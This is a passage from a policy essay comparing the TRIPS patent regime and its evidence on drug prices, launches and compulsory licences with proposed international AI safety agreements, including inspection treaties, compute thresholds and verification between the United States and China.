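The charge about cost is the easiest to test, and two reviews have collected the evidence. *Impacts of intellectual property provisions in trade treaties on access to medicine* (Islam, Kaplan and colleagues, 2019) covers only low- and middle-income countries. It draws on 14 studies, selected from 744 different titles found in seven databases. *What is the impact of intellectual property rules on access to medicines?* (Tenni, Moir and colleagues, 2022) also covers rich countries and is not limited to rules from trade agreements. It draws on 91 articles, selected from 3,004, and only about a third of the 91 included poor countries.

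Both reviews found that stronger protection generally goes with higher prices. Tenni and colleagues also found that generic drugs arrived later and that costs were higher for patients and governments. They did not calculate an average effect because the studies they reviewed measured such different things.

The estimated size of the effect depends heavily on the method. About half the studies that Islam and colleagues reviewed used economic models to forecast what a new rule would do. Most of these predicted price increases of 50% to more than 600%. Most studies that measured prices after a rule change found increases of 3% to about 50%, and a few found small decreases.

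In India, we can compare the predicted and measured effects of one patent reform on drug prices. In 2000 Watal estimated that patents on medicines would raise prices in the affected part of the market by at most 26% under one assumption about demand and 242% under another. India began granting the patents in 2005. Duggan, Garthwaite and Goyal examined sales from 2003 to 2012 and found that a drug's price rose by an average of 3–6% once it received a patent. The rise was larger for newer drugs and for those that only one company made. Sales fell by about 5%, too little to distinguish from chance.

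One reason for the small effect is that TRIPS did not require India to patent medicines invented before the treaty, and companies already making generic versions could often continue. Shadlen and colleagues add that the effects are slow to appear because companies file patents years before a drug reaches the market. A study done soon after a reform therefore includes many drugs that the reform does not cover. Many forecasts overstated the immediate cost, but the eventual cost may still be higher than the studies measured.

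Jordan accepted stricter rules when it joined the WTO and signed a trade agreement with the United States. One study found that spending on medicines there rose from $81 million in 1999 to $125 million in 2004, an increase of 17% after adjusting for inflation and higher sales. The researchers estimated that delayed generics cost private buyers about $18 million in 2004. Another study found that data exclusivity prevented generic competition for 79% of the medicines that 21 multinational companies launched in Jordan between 2001 and 2006. Islam and colleagues point out that comparing two years cannot separate the effect of the new rules from other changes in between, and that companies may have rushed to register generics in 1999, before the new patent law took effect.

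The figures from Guatemala are much larger. Medicines with data exclusivity cost 342% to 846% more than equivalent drugs without it, and some became open to generic competition in the United States before they did in Guatemala. But the price figures compare different products at the same time, so they do not show that the trade agreement raised the price of any one product by that amount. They also cover only what public health programmes paid.

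Forecasts for Thailand concern a trade agreement with the United States that the two governments never signed. One model predicted that ten extra years of patent life and long delays to generics would leave medicine prices 67% higher after twenty years. It assumed that Thais would consume 12% more medicine every year, which inflated the predicted spending.

Models can differ widely even for a rich country with good data, such as Canada. One predicted that Canada's trade agreement with the European Union would cost C$2.8 billion a year. A later model, which also included the new North American agreement, estimated C$410 million, with a possible range from C$40 million to C$1.4 billion. Researchers who studied 595 drugs launched in Canada between 1974 and 2012 found that successive laws strengthening patents had no systematic effect on how long brands remained free of competition.

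Some research contradicts the general finding. Bollyky found that spending on medicines did not grow faster in countries that had signed trade agreements with the United States than in countries that had not, and that patients did not shift from generics to brand-name drugs. Critics replied that the study examined the wrong drugs at the wrong times, since many of the stricter clauses had not yet come into force. Two other studies reported that stronger protection did not raise prices or was even associated with better access, but drug-industry associations had funded both studies, and Tenni and colleagues rated their quality as poor.

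The evidence that patent clauses raise prices, as critics claim, is much stronger than the evidence for the largest estimated increases. Evidence is scarcest for the poorest countries, where a moderate price rise could do the most harm.

### New medicines sooner, but for fewer people

Patients cannot buy a drug at any price if no company sells it in their country. Defenders of patents argue that protection encourages companies to launch their products in more places, and several large studies support this. Cockburn, Lanjouw and Schankerman studied 76 countries and found that moving from no drug patents to long ones cut launch delays for new drugs by about 55%, in both poorer and rich countries. Kyle and Qian studied 59 countries and found that patented drugs arrived sooner and sold in larger quantities, though at higher prices.

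Watal and Dai found that patents had a much weaker effect on drug launches in low-income markets. New drugs also did not reach South Korea faster after its trade agreement with the United States, which required protection beyond the patents the country already granted. Introducing patents may therefore matter more for launches than the stricter clauses that follow.

Borrell and Watal tried to weigh the two effects for new HIV medicines in poorer countries in the late 1990s. Patents made a drug more likely to be on sale, but reduced its sales by 59% once it was available. Overall, patents reduced sales by 34%. Without patents, the share of people with HIV who received the new drugs would have risen only from 0.88% to 1.18%. Patents kept treatment from many people, but poverty and weak health systems were a much larger obstacle at that time.

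### Corrections that few countries used

The HIV epidemic also led to the first major correction to TRIPS. By the late 1990s, about one in five South African adults had the virus, and patented treatment cost far more than most of them could pay. Drug companies sued the government over a law that would have allowed cheaper imports, then dropped the case in April 2001 amid public anger. The Cato Institute (2020), an American think tank that supports free trade, says the long controversy damaged the credibility of the companies, the governments behind them and the WTO.

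WTO ministers responded in November 2001 with the Doha Declaration on the TRIPS Agreement and Public Health. It states that TRIPS should not prevent members from protecting public health, and confirms that each member may decide on what grounds to grant a compulsory licence. The declaration did not amend the treaty. Its main effect was to make it harder for a rich country to claim that a licence was illegal.

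The declaration left one problem unsolved. Article 31 of TRIPS requires a compulsory licence to serve mainly the domestic market, so countries with drug factories cannot freely export under one to countries without factories, which gain little from granting licences themselves. Ministers asked for a solution by the end of 2002. That December, a letter in the Financial Times (2002) warned that the American drug lobby could block it. Members agreed on a waiver in August 2003, and in 2017 it became Article 31*bis*, the first amendment to TRIPS.

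Under this article, a country that needs a drug tells the WTO which one and how much. A second country then licenses a manufacturer to make exactly that amount, and the manufacturer must mark the packs or tablets so that nobody can divert them to richer markets. In its first twenty years the system produced one completed sale, when the Canadian company Apotex shipped an HIV medicine to Rwanda in 2008 and 2009. A manufacturer has little reason to go through the procedure for a single order of fixed size.

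In October 2020 India and South Africa proposed a much broader exception for COVID-19, which would have suspended patents, trade secrets and some other rights on vaccines, treatments and tests. Members took twenty months to agree on a narrower decision, in June 2022, and by then many vaccine makers had more doses than they could sell. The decision lets eligible developing countries authorise production of patented COVID-19 vaccines for five years and export them without the usual limit on exports. By early 2024 no government had told the WTO that it was using the decision, and members had failed to agree on extending it to treatments and tests.

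Ordinary compulsory licences have had more effect. Tenni and colleagues include a count of 24 verified licences in 17 countries between 2001 and 2010, with much less activity after 2006. A broader count that also included proposals and licences for government use found 100 cases up to 2016, most of them concerning HIV. Thailand's licences on seven drugs saved its government an estimated $370 million over five years, and an Indian licence made generic versions of the cancer drug sorafenib available for 97% less.

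A government may also get a discount by threatening to grant a licence. In one study, requests for licences led to lower prices in a quarter of cases without a grant. The number of licences granted therefore understates the value of the right to grant them. But a small country cannot threaten very convincingly if it fears trade retaliation or has no company able to copy the drug.

### What would be different for AI

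These criticisms concern patents, and the comparison with AI here is an inference. The largest difference is who pays. When the United States persuades Jordan to accept data exclusivity, American drug companies earn more in Jordan. If it persuaded France to require outside testing of new AI models, French developers would bear the cost, and American developers would gain only if they already had to run similar tests. A reciprocal agreement would also oblige the United States to impose the duty at home, so a state that demands a safety duty usually has to accept costs for its own companies.

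AI companies would therefore have less reason than Pfizer did to campaign for strict rules abroad, but they might still want to write the rules. Governments rely on developers for much of what they know about how models work, as they relied on the Intellectual Property Committee for its expertise. A company could use that reliance to secure a test that its models already pass. A large company might also welcome an expensive procedure that smaller rivals could not afford. The danger that Sell describes would remain, but it could lead to weak rules as easily as harsh ones.

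AI duties also might not ratchet up as patent rules did. Drug companies profited from each additional year of protection, so they had a reason to ask for more at the next negotiation. No industry earns comparable profits from a longer list of incidents to report. Unless some other group persistently demands improvement, AI duties could stay where the first agreement put them while the technology moves on. A committee with the power to tighten the technical annexes, as Kushe and Mugdha propose, would reduce that risk. But it could repeat ACTA's mistake if it changed the rules in private and legislators learned of the changes only afterwards.

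Pressure on weaker states is a more direct parallel. A small country with no frontier developer might have to ban AI services from uncertified countries to keep its own access to the market. Its hospitals and companies would lose those services, although the country had done nothing to create the risk. The lesson of the textile bargain is that compensation should be specific enough to check whether it arrived. A stated amount of computing power or testing tools would meet that condition better than a general promise of trade.

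The evidence on drug launches suggests another drawback, since patents draw companies into a market but a safety duty may keep them out. Shadlen and colleagues note that drug companies sometimes threaten to withdraw from small markets that control prices, and an AI developer could do the same if a small country required its own test. Countries could reduce this risk by accepting one another's test results.

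Bhagwati's questions also have different answers for AI. A country that refused to patent medicines mainly cost foreign companies some income, but one that lets a developer release a dangerous model may expose people elsewhere to attacks, which gives other states a better reason to want common rules. But countries affect one another in countless ways, and Panagariya doubts that the WTO could require an agreement for every such effect without wrecking the trading system. Someone could accept that doubt and still favour shared AI duties in a separate treaty, with or without trade penalties.

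## The view that frontier AI needs inspection and security agreements

Trade penalties come after a violation, which often works for patents because a company that loses sales to an illegal copy can recover money later. Some researchers fear AI failures that no later payment could repair, so they look to the agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological technology as models. States that join those agreements accept limits on what they may build, and some let foreign inspectors check that they comply.

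### What inspectors found and what they missed

In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) compared five agreements on technologies with both civilian and military uses. They looked at each agreement's purpose, powers and governance, and how others responded when a state broke it.

| Agreement | Who checks | Known or alleged breach | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Iran's secret nuclear programme | UN sanctions, then a deal in 2015 |
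| START treaties on long-range nuclear weapons | The United States and Russia inspect each other | Russia halted inspections in 2022 | The United States revoked Russian inspectors' visas |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | Syria went on using chemical weapons after joining in 2013 | The OPCW suspended some of Syria's rights, while Russia blocked action at the UN |
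| Wassenaar Arrangement on arms and dual-use exports | Nobody; members exchange information | Russia blocked updates to the control lists | Other members added their own export controls |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Nobody; members report on themselves | The Soviet Biopreparat programme | Defectors revealed it |

Iran had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but around the turn of the century it began secret nuclear work under a programme called the Amad Plan. An Iranian opposition group exposed this work in 2002. IAEA inspectors investigated and found that Iran had broken its obligations. The agency cannot punish anyone, so it reported Iran to the UN Security Council, which imposed sanctions. In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to limit its nuclear programme and accept extensive monitoring in return for relief from the sanctions.

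The United States left that deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions. Some critics thought Iran might still be hiding work, although IAEA reports showed that it was complying at first. Iran reduced its compliance as the American sanctions intensified. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) recounts that American and Israeli strikes on Iran began on 28 February 2026. The inspectors had confirmed a tip about the secret programme rather than discovering it themselves. They then tracked compliance with a detailed agreement accurately, but their favourable reports did not keep the United States in it.

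The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans a class of weapons but provides for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a secret biological weapons programme, Biopreparat, from 1973 to 1991. The programme employed more than 50,000 people, stockpiled anthrax and smallpox, and prepared some of these agents for use on intercontinental missiles. From 1987 members were supposed to file annual reports on their laboratories, but a state could leave a secret programme out. Western governments learned how large Biopreparat was only after two of its scientists defected, in 1989 and 1992.

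Wasil and colleagues conclude that verification is essential. The cases support this but do not prove that inspectors would have caught Biopreparat. When the United States rejected a proposed inspection system in 2001, its ambassador objected that a state could still hide work in facilities it had no duty to declare. Insiders or political opponents exposed both secret programmes. Protecting employees who report violations might therefore help an AI agreement as much as hiring inspectors.

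### A treaty with the power to pause

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals made since 2023 and outlines a "conditional" treaty, under which developers could keep building more powerful models as long as each one passed the required checks. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and the authors think it would need both the United States and China.

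AI safety institutes, the public bodies that several governments have set up to test models, would do much of the work. They would choose a threshold of training compute and revise it over time. The proposals in the review set the threshold for regulation anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range, so the institutes would have little agreement to build on.

Above the threshold, each developer would undergo three kinds of audit. Institutes or other public bodies would test the model for dangerous abilities at intervals during its development, with access to some of its inner workings. Accredited private auditors could check whether the company protects its model from theft and whether it manages risk properly. Cloud companies would also have to report how much computing power their customers use.

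Suppose an institute tests a half-trained model and finds that it can guide a novice through making a pathogen. If the institute judges the risk unacceptable, the state must make sure the developer pauses. Training can continue only if the institute is convinced that the model is safe enough, so an unclear result counts against the developer.

That rule depends heavily on tests that are still immature. Britain's institute said in 2024 that its evaluations could not certify a system as safe. Institutes that applied the rule strictly might pause nearly every large model, while a looser approach might lead them to approve models with dangers the tests had missed. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that institutes could also require a safety case, a structured argument that the risk stays below a set level. The American nuclear regulator, for example, aims to keep the chance of damage to a reactor's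 core below one in 10,000 per year, but AI developers have no accepted way to calculate such a figure.

The power to pause also depends on individual governments. An institute may get deep access only to models from its own country, so the other members would have to trust its results. The government that pays for the institute would have to enforce the pause, perhaps against its most valuable company. The treaty outline includes no penalty for a government that refuses. Scholefield and colleagues see trade and the sharing of AI's benefits as the most promising incentives for attracting members, which brings their position close to that of the advocates of market access.

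### From advance warning to a halt

The most complete draft treaty of this kind comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to stop the development of AI far more capable than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for smaller runs above 10²². The ban would have covered DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

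The treaty would require owners of more than 16 advanced chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to keep them in monitored facilities, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. It would also restrict research into training methods that could get around its limits. Countries that did not join could face sanctions.

The United States and China would lead the coalition. According to MIRI's *Summary*, a council initially made up of those two countries would need to approve surprise inspections unanimously. Either country could apparently veto an inspection of itself, although the draft also supports each country's independent efforts to check on the other. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

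Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers a more modest agreement, in which the United States and China declare every training run above a set size in advance and let a joint secretariat monitor it. AI laboratories and cloud companies would keep records that they could not secretly alter. The secretariat would compare these records with lists of chips and request access if the two did not match. Neither country would have to stop building, but each would get some warning of what the other was doing. This is duty (c) with an international check added, and it is the most plausible of these proposals because it requires the least of either side. Daley warns that it still depends on both governments doubting that a small lead would last. A country that expected a permanent lead would have little reason to warn its rival.

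In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. In treaties between two states, the parties nearly always inspected each other, while treaties with many members used an international body about half the time. For an AI treaty with many members, Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new inspectorate modelled on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. It would continuously monitor data on power grids, chip exports and cloud services, and visit sites when something looked wrong.

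They would also let unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically. Under existing treaties, a state must accuse another before a surprise inspection can begin, and states have not done so when the suspect had a powerful protector. Staffing would be difficult because nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a frontier developer may earn between $500,000 and $3 million.

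Unlike minimum patent terms, limits on AI also need a way to end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends restrictions for a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing them. In extraordinary circumstances a state could leave with four months' notice. Finke chose that figure because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, and members would want time to respond if an outsider began to catch up.

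### The argument from irreversible harm

The case for stopping breaches in advance rests on three premises.

1. A breach of an AI safety duty could cause harm that nobody can reverse.
2. A penalty imposed afterwards does not undo that harm.
3. The threat of a penalty does not reliably prevent the breach.

If all three are true, someone has to find the breach and stop it before the harm occurs. Advocates usually leave the third implicit, but the conclusion does not follow without it.

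Scher and colleagues support the first premise with a 2023 survey of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Of those who answered, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. These estimates are guesses about an unprecedented event, but the premise requires only a serious possibility. The premise also covers smaller harms, such as the theft of a model, because nobody can be sure of recovering every copy. It does not cover every harm that governments worry about. For example, if a hiring system rejects people unfairly, its maker can correct the system and compensate them.

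The second premise is hard to dispute. A tariff on a country's fruit does not retrieve a stolen model.

Market penalties could deter some violators more easily than others. Suppose a developer could earn $200 million by skipping a test and would lose $1 billion in foreign sales if caught. Cheating then pays only if the chance of getting caught is below 20%, so a market penalty with decent monitoring could deter the developer. A government that expects a forbidden model to give it a permanent lead is harder to deter, because it may believe that nobody will be able to punish it afterwards.

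Even if all three premises hold, the check need not come from a security treaty, since the certification plan of Trager and colleagues also includes licences before large training runs. The argument is therefore strong against relying on disputes after the fact, as TRIPS does, but much weaker against using market access to get countries to write prior checks into national law.

How far it applies to the three example duties is an inference.

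- For duty (a), publication and incident reporting, it mostly fails. A company that has not published its safety framework can still publish it, and an incident report always comes after the incident. Theft of a model is the main exception, because a prompt warning might help others prepare before the thieves use it.
- For duty (b), outside testing before release, it holds when the release is permanent. A developer that lets people download a model cannot recall the copies, whereas one that runs the model on its own computers can switch it off. If a model is dangerous during training or internal use, a test just before release comes too late.
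- For duty (c), notification of large training runs, it holds for the timing. Daley remarks that discovering a run after someone has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". But notice only gives a regulator time, and the regulator would also need the legal power to stop the run.

### The reply from the trade side

Advocates of trade linkage can point out that inspection treaties rely on sanctions too. The IAEA and the OPCW have to take serious violations to the Security Council, where Russia's vetoes protected Syria. The United States and China also have vetoes, so an AI inspectorate that depended on the Council could do little against the two countries that matter most. Scher and colleagues would use economic sanctions, and Daley lists suspended market access among the possible penalties. An inspectorate changes how other states learn of a breach, but they may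 still have only trade measures to respond with.

Inspection agreements can also take a long time. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to enforce a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. They never settled the difference, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors. Scientists later spent two decades developing ways to verify a complete ban. The TRIPS talks were shorter, but even their eight years would be too long for AI. Daley suggests that experts start testing methods together in brief rounds before governments fix their positions. Some joint work has begun. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group that includes American and Chinese researchers, set out three approaches to checking each country's commitments. They caution that the methods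 differ in maturity and need more research and testing.

Rivals also fear that inspectors would learn industrial and military secrets. Records of chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, or how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power. Daley describes a cycle in which a government restricts access to prevent spying, the other side becomes less certain that the government is complying, and domestic opponents of the agreement use the doubt to demand more intrusive checks, which make spying easier. Even the Carnegie Endowment (2026), which supports talks between the United States and China on AI risks, wants clear limits on what each side shares. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* adds that there is no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

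Rivals have accepted close inspection when they feared each other's weapons enough. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Those inspectors were looking for one type of missile. AI inspectors would have a harder task, because the same chips in a data centre can train a medical model one week and a cyberweapon the next.

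## Did trade linkage change patent law and practice?

TRIPS certainly changed countries' patent statutes. There is less evidence that it changed what courts and customs officers do, and less still that it led to new medicines for the diseases of poor countries. An AI agreement could likewise produce many new laws without making developers more careful.

### Laws on the books

Shadlen and colleagues count only two countries that allowed patents on medicines in 1960, Britain and the United States. By 2005 about 130 countries did. TRIPS caused only part of that rise. Most rich countries changed their laws between the mid-1970s and the early 1990s, and post-communist states followed in the early 1990s. After 1995, most of the countries that began allowing these patents were developing countries carrying out their TRIPS obligations.

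Before TRIPS, more than 40 countries gave medicines no patent protection, according to the WHO's *Globalization, TRIPS and access to pharmaceuticals*. Correa's higher figure may include countries that changed their laws during the negotiations.

Developing countries had until 2005 at the latest to comply, except for the poorest. Those countries originally had until 2006, but WTO members later extended their deadline for medicines to 2016 and then to 2033. Countries that joined the WTO after 1995 generally had to comply at once (Kyle and McGahan, 2011, *Investments in Pharmaceuticals Before and After TRIPS*).

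These counts cover only formal law. Shadlen and colleagues caution that some West African states inherited French or British patent systems at independence but gave patents little protection in practice.

The TRIPS Council still reviews new legislation. At its November 2026 meeting, 11 members notified it of laws, and it finished reviewing Samoa's legislation and began reviewing Vanuatu's, according to the WTO's *Members review LDC support, discuss public health and small business IP assistance* (2026). Most countries filed their original laws long ago, so the notifications increasingly concern amendments.

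### India's mailbox

India used the extra years allowed for medicines, so it had to run a "mailbox" for patent applications from 1995. An invention has to be new when the inventor applies, so an application without a valid filing date might be worthless ten years later.

On 31 December 1994, India's president set up the mailbox by a temporary ordinance, which expired the following March. A bill to replace it passed the lower house of Parliament but lapsed when Parliament was dissolved in May 1996. Meanwhile, the government instructed its patent offices to keep storing the applications without examining them. By October 1997 they held 1,924 applications, 531 of them from American applicants, and had rejected none.

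The United States brought a case anyway. India's Patents Act still excluded medicines, and under it the head of the patent office "shall refuse" an application for anything unpatentable. A competitor could therefore ask an Indian court to order the office to reject an application in the mailbox. India replied that its instructions were legally valid, but it never showed the judges their text.

The WTO's Appellate Body ruled in *India* (1997) that the mailbox lacked "a sound legal basis". It was not persuaded that an unpublished instruction could override an act of Parliament. But it narrowed the panel's earlier ruling, which had called for India to remove any reasonable doubt about the future of the applications. India could choose its own method, as long as it was secure under Indian law. India amended the Patents Act in 1999.

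The judges could decide the case almost entirely by reading documents. India lost even though its patent offices had stored the applications, because its written law contradicted this practice. If an AI agreement worked the same way, a government that relied on informal promises from its developers could lose a case even if every developer kept its promise.

### Canada's patent terms and stockpiles

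Two complaints against Canada also depended mainly on the text of its law. For older patents, Canada set the term at seventeen years from grant, whereas TRIPS requires at least twenty from filing. If an inventor applied in January 1988 and received the patent in January 1990, it would expire in January 2007, a year too early. The *First Submission of the United States* (1999) called the case "an exceedingly simple one". The WTO's judges agreed that the Canadian term was too short, and applied the longer one to patents already in force when Canada's TRIPS obligations began.

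The European Communities challenged two exceptions in Canadian patent law that let generic companies make a patented medicine before the patent expired. One let them make enough to apply for regulatory approval. The other let them stockpile it during the patent's last six months for sale on the day of expiry. UNCTAD's *Canada-Patent Protection of Pharmaceutical Products* reports that in 2000 a panel accepted the first exception but rejected the second.

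The Europeans also argued that Canada was discriminating against medicines. That claim failed because they could not show the exceptions applied only to medicines. Canada said it would fully implement the ruling but needed a reasonable time to do so (Raghavan 2000, *Panel Narrows Public Policy Options*).

### China's enforcement

The American complaint against China in 2007 concerned copyright and trademarks rather than patents, but it tested the same enforcement rules. TRIPS requires criminal penalties for deliberate piracy and counterfeiting "on a commercial scale". China prosecuted only above thresholds such as 500 copies of a DVD or about $7,000 worth of counterfeit goods. The United States argued that these thresholds shielded smaller illegal businesses from prosecution.

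The American Society of International Law's *WTO Panel Report on Consistency of Chinese Intellectual Property Standards* explains why this claim failed. The panel took "commercial scale" to mean the usual size of business for a given product in a given market. If a typical Chinese DVD stall stocked 300 discs, a pirate with 400 would be operating on a commercial scale but would escape prosecution under a 500-disc threshold. If a typical seller stocked 5,000, the same threshold might be acceptable.

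The United States therefore needed figures on Chinese markets. It offered press articles and industry reports on police raids, many of which had seized too few goods to meet the thresholds. The panel found that this evidence did not show what normal trade looked like. It ruled only that the United States had not proved that China's thresholds violated TRIPS, not that they complied.

Two narrower claims against written rules succeeded. One rule denied copyright to works that Chinese censors had prohibited, and the other let customs officers auction counterfeit goods after removing only the false trademark. On another customs claim, the panel stressed that TRIPS required officials to have the power to destroy counterfeit goods but did not require them to use it. Another government could still argue that officials never use such a power, although ASIL expects the evidence to be hard to gather.

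The United States and China each claimed that the WTO panel had affirmed their position, according to Mara's *Parties Accept WTO Dispute Settlement Report On China IP Protection* (2009). In *United States Wins WTO Dispute Over Deficiencies*, the USTR called the findings "an important victory". But China could comply by amending a few regulations, and it could keep its criminal thresholds, the main target of the complaint.

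In the four cases, complainants did well when they could point to a statute and badly when they had to prove what happened in practice. Complainants under an AI agreement would probably have the same difficulty. Other governments could easily see whether France had passed a law requiring outside tests of new models. To show that the French regulator accepted superficial tests, they would need the test records and an agreed standard for a proper test. Negotiators could make this easier to prove by requiring the regulator to complete a test of every model above the threshold, rather than only allowing it to.

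### Research on new medicines

Companies argued that patents in more countries would pay for more research, including research on diseases that mainly affect the poor. Kyle and McGahan tested this by using clinical trials for each disease as a measure of research effort. Each disease is more common in some countries than others, and countries introduced patents at different times. If patents encouraged research everywhere, trials for a disease should have increased as the countries where it was common began granting patents.

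Trials increased for diseases common in rich countries with patent protection, but research on diseases concentrated in poorer countries did not increase when those countries introduced patents. The data ended in 2006, only a year after the last big deadline for developing countries. New drugs took four to ten years to develop, so the study could have missed a slower response.

Patents are still unlikely to prompt much more research on drugs for poor patients. Developing a drug in the 1990s cost about $400–500 million on average. Suppose a patent lets a company earn an extra $2 a year from each of 5 million patients over 12 years. That brings in $120 million, which would not repay the research even if the drug were certain to work. One estimate that Kyle and McGahan cite links a 10% rise in demand for a type of drug to a 5–8% rise in research spending on it, but patents do little to enlarge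 a market where patients have almost no money.

Studies of domestic inventors also found modest effects. Qian studied reforms between 1978 and 2002 and found that stronger patents alone did not increase domestic research, and that their effect depended on a country's level of development. An analysis of drug patent applications at the European Patent Office found that domestic innovation rose after reforms, but only briefly, and about half as much in developing countries as in developed ones.

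The studies of launch delays found that patents brought existing drugs to some markets sooner, so the reforms did affect trade. But the reforms largely failed to produce the research that might have justified them to the poorest countries. AI duties could fall short in the same way if every developer filed its reports on time but nobody used them to make a model safer.

### What made governments change their laws

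WTO rulings cannot explain most of the change. Syam (2022), in *A Review of WTO Disputes on TRIPS*, counted 42 TRIPS disputes in the WTO's first 27 years. Only 15 were against developing countries, and only four of those had led to an adopted ruling. None was against any of the poorest members. Since 2001, China had been the only developing country to face a complaint from a developed one.

The possibility of a case had a wider effect. About as many disputes ended in a settlement as in a ruling, and some governments conceded more than TRIPS required. TRIPS required Pakistan to set up a mailbox for patent applications and give temporary exclusive marketing rights to some of the drugs they covered. Pakistan also promised that these rights would have no exceptions, not even for compulsory licences, which TRIPS did not require. Argentina agreed that it would grant licences to remedy anti-competitive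 conduct only if its competition authority had first found an abuse of market power. Syam cites research suggesting that fear of complaints led countries to comply more strictly than they had to.

Brazil gave up less. The United States complained about a Brazilian rule that allowed compulsory licences for unused patents. Brazil kept the rule but promised to consult the United States before applying it to American companies, and the United States then withdrew its complaint.

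The United States also exerted pressure outside the WTO. Under a 1988 law known as Special 301, it publishes an annual list of countries with weak protection. Countries on the ordinary watch lists face no automatic penalty, but those in the most serious category can face an investigation and tariffs. *The Trips Enforcement Dispute* recounts that before China joined the WTO in 2001, American officials threatened it with sanctions, the loss of normal tariff treatment and opposition to its membership.

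Such pressure did not always succeed. The United States complained at the WTO that Argentina gave drug companies no exclusive rights over their test data. Argentina would promise to change its law only if WTO judges ruled that TRIPS required it. The United States never asked for that ruling and instead pursued the demand through Special 301 and trade agreements. When Thailand granted compulsory licences on medicines, the United States moved it to the Priority Watch List, the more serious of the two watch lists, but the licences still saved the Thai government money.

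Many governments changed their patent laws so that they could join an international body. Spain and Portugal agreed to introduce medicine patents when they entered the European Community in 1986, according to a chronology by KEI, a group that campaigns for access to medicines. TRIPS tied patent law to membership in the same way for nearly the whole world, and it set deadlines, so governments could not put off the change forever.

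Technical assistance probably mattered less. Developed countries still report to the TRIPS Council on workshops and training for poorer members. Such help can enable a small patent office to draft and apply a law, but there is little evidence that it persuaded governments opposed to medicine patents.

Many countries faced several of these influences at once, so it is hard to measure how much each one mattered. Making the basic standards a condition of WTO membership seems to have done the most to spread them, because dozens of countries adopted them without ever losing a WTO dispute. Direct American pressure and the wish for a trade agreement explain more of the TRIPS-plus clauses. For AI, this suggests that the benefit offered for joining may matter more than the procedure for punishing violations. That benefit would have to be something governments could not already get through the WTO.

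### Do penalties work in other treaties?

Trager and colleagues support their plan with evidence that treaties work best when they involve trade or financial penalties. The broadest review of such evidence is a 2022 study led by the legal scholar Steven Hoffman. His team went through 24,096 records from 11 databases, as he explains in an article for Democracy Without Borders. They found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties between more than two countries, and statistically combined the results of the 82 higher-quality studies in a meta-analysis.

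Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, shipping and security had no measurable effect overall. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman recommend caution about new treaties in those areas unless they include enforcement, such as financial sanctions or the expulsion of members. Enforcement was the only design choice that showed promise outside trade and finance. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency showed no clear link with better results.

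The success of trade treaties is weak evidence that attaching other goals to them works. When two countries lower tariffs, exporters benefit directly and have a reason to defend the agreement. A safety duty does not gain such supporters just because it appears in the same document. The review did link the GATT to less child labour, but the GATT did not threaten tariffs against countries that let children work. The result is therefore better evidence of trade's side effects than of what happens when trade is made conditional.

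The finding on enforcement is more relevant, but it may not show that penalties make treaties more successful. Governments choose which treaties will carry penalties, and may accept them mainly where they already expect to comply. Treaties with penalties would then look more successful even if the penalties had no effect.

The method also limits what a negotiator can learn from the results. To compare studies on different subjects, the researchers converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of uncertainty). This score shows how clearly an effect stands out from chance, but not how large it is. An effect of 2 percentage points with a standard error of 0.5 scores 4, while an effect of 20 points with a standard error of 10 scores only 2.

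The timing of the effects raises another doubt about the role of penalties. Studies found larger effects when they measured from the signing of a treaty, before penalties could apply, than from its ratification or entry into force. Governments may have acted early because they expected the penalties, or, as Poirier and Hoffman suggest, the negotiations themselves may have changed their behaviour.

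The review gives moderate support for including some penalty in an AI agreement. It does not show that the penalty should be a tariff on other goods, since a separate treaty can also include sanctions and expulsion. It also suggests that agreements among fewer countries tend to work better, which favours starting with a small group. The poor result for transparency is a reason to avoid an agreement that only asks governments to report on themselves. That result is less relevant to a duty for developers to disclose incidents, because the review examined treaties between states rather than rules for companies.

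### What lasts when the pressure ends

Countries suspended some TRIPS-plus clauses as soon as those clauses lost political support. When the United States left the Trans-Pacific Partnership, the other eleven countries turned it into the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), signed in 2018. They suspended 22 provisions, half of them in the intellectual property chapter, including term extension and data exclusivity for both ordinary and biological medicines. The countries could still restore the clauses by agreement, for instance if the United States returned.

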